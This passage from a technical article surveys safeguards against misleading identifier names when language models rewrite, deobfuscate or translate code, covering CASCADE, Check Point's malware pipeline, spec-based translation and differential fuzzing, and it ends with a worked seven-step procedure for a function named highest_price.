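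A more selective approach replaces only suspicious names. Mu and colleagues trained EP-Shield, a model with 7 billion parameters, to rate how natural the names in a program are and to replace the unnatural ones. When attacks on names had made the older model CodeBERT give wrong answers, EP-Shield restored the right answer in 99% of cases for detecting duplicate code and 91% for summarizing code. It restored between 69% and 77% for identifying a program's author, a task it had not been trained for. At the recommended threshold, it wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of clean programs.

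Those attacks mostly produced odd names such as `swapBlace`. A name like `highest_price` looks natural, so a filter can detect that it is false only by analyzing what the function does.

### During the rewrite: letting a fixed tool make the changes

A second approach lets the model read the code but not edit it. Google uses this approach to examine malicious JavaScript, as Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, describe. Their system undoes one kind of obfuscation, the hiding of strings by the popular tool Obfuscator.IO. It works in five steps:

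1. A filter selects the files that Obfuscator.IO appears to have processed.
2. The system numbers the top-level statements in each file. It asks Gemini 2.5 Flash which ones contain the string table, the function that fetches strings from it, and the code that rotates the table into its correct order. Gemini replies with statement numbers and writes no code.
3. A check confirms that these statements depend on each other in the expected way. If they don't, the system ignores Gemini's answer.
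4. The system loads the statements into a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can safely run them. It can now call the fetching function with any number and get the real string.
5. A compiler tool called JSIR works out which values in the rest of the program are constant. For example, if `x(a, b)` returns `getString(a - 1)`, JSIR reduces `x(439, 101)` to `getString(438)`. The sandbox runs that call, and JSIR inserts the result, such as `"Hello World!"`.

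To test the system, Jiang and colleagues obfuscated about 2,900 ordinary scripts at four levels of strength. Gemini returned an answer for 99.3% of the files, and 99.56% of those answers were correct. It found the right statements in 98.8% of all files, and in 96.3% of those obfuscated at the strongest level. The later steps restored an average of 945 strings per file in 2.3 seconds.

The paper also reports a 98.93% success rate for these later steps, but it counts a file as a success if the system finished it within 60 seconds without crashing. The researchers did not run the original and restored programs to compare their behavior. If Gemini picks the wrong function and the check misses it, the compiler will insert wrong values throughout the program.

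Still, this design prevents many errors a model could make if it wrote the code itself. Jiang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to deobfuscate a program that prints "world hello". The model worked out the correct text in its reasoning, then answered "hello world", probably because that phrase is much more common. CASCADE gets the string by running the program's own code, so the model can't swap in a more familiar phrase.

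The security company Check Point takes the separation further in its pipeline for JSCeal, malware that steals cryptocurrency and passwords. *Breaking the Seal* (hasherezade, 2026) describes how fixed rules decode the strings, put scrambled blocks back in order and remove functions that only call other functions. In an optional last stage, a language model suggests function names. The pipeline produced readable output for all 23 samples without running the malware.

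Fixed rules can also be wrong. In one published example, the scrambled function lists its blocks in the order 3, 2, 1, 0, 4, but the restored version runs them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 0. As printed, the scrambled version rejects the protocol `wss` and the restored version accepts it. This may only be a mistake in the article, but running both versions on the same input would reveal such a difference.

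Check Point tested the naming stage with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The two models chose the same name for only 9.3% of more than 21,000 functions, although different names can both be right. In a manual check of 142 functions, Sonnet's name was reasonable for 139 and GPT's for 120. When the name also had to be informative, the counts fell to 128 and 30. For example, GPT called one function `findCertificate`, although the function then deletes the certificate it finds.

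In one case, surrounding code that decrypts browser data misled Sonnet into naming a function `decryptLocalStateFile`, when the function decrypts a Windows master key. A wrong name can also lead to more errors, because the tool names the simplest functions first and then shows the model those names along with the functions that call them. The article sensibly advises analysts to treat a proposed name as a hypothesis and the function body as the evidence.

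Neither pipeline would correct a name that was false before obfuscation. If the string table contains `attraction` as the name of a repelling force, the decoding step will restore `attraction`. The code will behave the same, but the name will still misdescribe it. The recovered string may also influence a model that suggests names later, but any resulting errors will be limited to names because the model can't edit the operations.

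### Through a description: translating from a specification

A model can also be separated from misleading names by having it work from a description of what the program does. In one request, the model writes the description from the source code, and in a second, it writes the new program from the description alone. Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Source Code* by using GPT-5.2 to translate 300 short C programs into Rust. They told the model to describe what each program guarantees, not how it works, and to leave out all variable and function names.

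To check some of the descriptions, the model also wrote a new C program from each one, and the researchers ran it on the available tests. If the program failed, the model revised the description, up to three times.

| What GPT-5.2 translated from | Passes on first attempt | Passes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| C code | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| Checked description | 91.3% | 95.3% |
| Unchecked description | 72.0% | 86.3% |
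| C code and checked description | 93.7% | 98.3% |

The unchecked descriptions often left out something important. One program calculates a cube root by improving a first guess until it is close enough. The description omitted the first guess, so the Rust version started from a different number and printed a slightly different answer. Checking the descriptions fixed many such errors, but the same tests were used to check the descriptions and then to score the translations, so the 95.3% may be too high for new inputs. Checking also raised the cost of translating the 300 programs to about $17, compared with just over $4 for translating the code directly.

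GPT-5.2 carried over variable names from the C code in 98% of direct translations. Translating from a description of the code prevents this copying, much as Guzmán Lorenzo's request for a fresh implementation removed most false names. But Tadesse and colleagues did not test false names, which would still be in the input of the model that writes the description.

The description removes the false cue only if the model writing it follows the comparison in `highest_price` rather than the name. It will then write "returns the smallest value", and the translator won't receive the word "highest". If the model follows the name, it will write "returns the largest value", and the translator, which has only that description, will almost certainly write `max`. Checking the description against the original program would expose the error if a test used two different prices. Giving the translator the code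 as well as the description would expose it to the false name again.

It is safer to neutralize a program's names and comments before describing it. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) does part of this when generating descriptions of software tools for AI applications. It removes all comments before the model reads the code, and a second model filters promotional words such as "best" out of the identifiers. That filter targets exaggeration, so it might well miss an ordinary false name such as `attraction`.

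In June 2026, Wang, Jiang and colleagues proposed a different check in *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations*. Their system, Multisage, gives the translator the source code along with a summary, notes on library functions, and test cases. To find unreliable statements in this material, it makes three to five variants of the program that behave the same way and describes each one separately. If the descriptions don't agree well enough, it keeps only the statements that appear, in similar words, in the descriptions of at least half the variants.

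Multisage raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate in translating 164 C++ problems into Java from 79.9% to 95.7%. Without the consistency check, the rate was 87.2%. But the check tests only whether a description stays the same across variants of the code. The variants differ in their expressions, control flow and library calls but keep the same names, so a false name could lead to the same false statement every time, and that statement would pass the check. Adding variants with neutral names should expose the error, but nobody appears to have tried this.

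### After the rewrite: a second agent looks for differences

The last safeguard is to search for an input on which the original and the rewrite produce different outputs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a system that does this, ACToR, in *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation*. One agent translates a C program into Rust until the translation passes a small set of tests. A second agent reads both programs, builds a fuzzer suited to them and searches for such inputs. The system adds these inputs to the tests, and the first agent repairs its translation. Neither agent can change the C program, and the first agent can't edit the tests.

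A false name may influence which inputs the second agent tries, but it can't influence the verdict, which comes from running both programs.

Searching for disagreements can make up for a weaker translator. On six small programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the second agent passed 98.2% of the tests, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 working alone passed 94.7%. On 57 larger utilities, the system with Sonnet did better on 32 and worse on 3. The search also worked better than writing tests to reach more lines of code, raising the pass rate by up to 36.7%.

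The search still misses errors. Hassnain's re-test, which lists the system as ACTOR, found defects in about a quarter of the translations it checked. The system also accepts any test that runs successfully on the C program, so some mismatches may be false alarms caused by undefined behavior.

*Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) describes TRAIL, a system that translates C into Rust and learns general translation rules from its mistakes. A second agent writes small C programs designed to break those rules. One rule was to preserve the length of a C text buffer. A test program showed that the Rust version could then include the unused zero bytes after the text, so TRAIL revised the rule to stop at the first zero.

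With GPT-5.4-mini, TRAIL translated 69 of 100 projects so that they passed all their tests, compared with 63 without challenging the learned rules and 56 with no learned rules. Challenging the rules also raised the totals for the two other models in the study, by 5 and 13 projects. This improves the translator for future work, but it doesn't search for errors in a finished translation as ACToR does, so it can't replace that final check.

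### A worked procedure for `highest_price`

The procedure below combines these remedies because each catches errors that another would miss. The example task is simplifying `highest_price`, with the comment about the `IndexError`. Researchers have tested renaming and differential fuzzing separately, but not the whole sequence. Steps marked "untested" are recommendations without direct evidence that they protect a rewrite from false names.

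1. **Save the original and read its comments (untested).** Keep a copy of the program, its comments and the test harness where the model can't edit them. A person turns the comment into a requirement: an empty list must raise an `IndexError`. This prevents the loss of requirements that exist only in comments.

2. **Replace the names (untested as a defense for rewriting).** The model will see only this version:

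    ```python
    def f1(v1):
        v2 = v1[0]
        for v3 in v1:
            if v3 < v2: v2 = v3
        return v2
    ```

Running the rewritten code against the original and through the project's tests catches a renaming that breaks the program, for example because a caller uses `prices` as a keyword argument.

3. **Ask for the rewrite.** Include the requirement about empty lists in the request. Nothing now suggests that the function should return the highest price. A good answer is:

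    ```python
    def f1(v1):
        if not v1: raise IndexError
        return min(v1)
    ```

4. **Fuzz the rewrite against the original.** Use held-out lists, including an empty list, a single price and several different prices. If the model wrote `max` anyway, the list `[30, 10, 20]` will expose it. The empty list will catch a missing `IndexError`. This step has the strongest evidence behind it.

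5. **Ask for an independent name (untested).** Start a new session, show the model only the rewritten `f1`, and ask for a name and a one-sentence description. It might suggest `smallest_value`. This catches the false name, which fuzzing can't do. Compare the meanings rather than the exact words, since Check Point's two models chose identical names for fewer than one function in ten. Queyrut and colleagues give a harmless example, in which a model wrote `getResource` for `getURL`. "Highest" and "smallest" make opposite predictions, and running the function on `[30, 10, 20]` shows which is right.

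6. **Restore the original names and test again.** Use the map to turn `f1` back into `highest_price`, then repeat the fuzzing and the project's tests. This catches leftover placeholders and callers that no longer find the function.

7. **Have a person resolve the conflict (untested).** The reviewer sees the old name, the suggested name, the comment and the result for `[30, 10, 20]`. If other code relies on getting the lowest price, the reviewer can correct the name everywhere, or keep it and add a warning if outside callers use it. If the function was supposed to return the highest price, the code has a bug, and fixing it belongs in a separate change. This catches the case in which the name was right all along.

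The independent name can't show whether the numbers are prices, weights or temperatures, because the code works the same way for all of them. The reviewer has to learn that from the calling code or from someone who knows the program.

Applying all seven steps to every small function would take a lot of work. A team can run fuzzing automatically on all code and reserve the naming and review steps for code from untrusted sources and for functions that many other parts of the program call.
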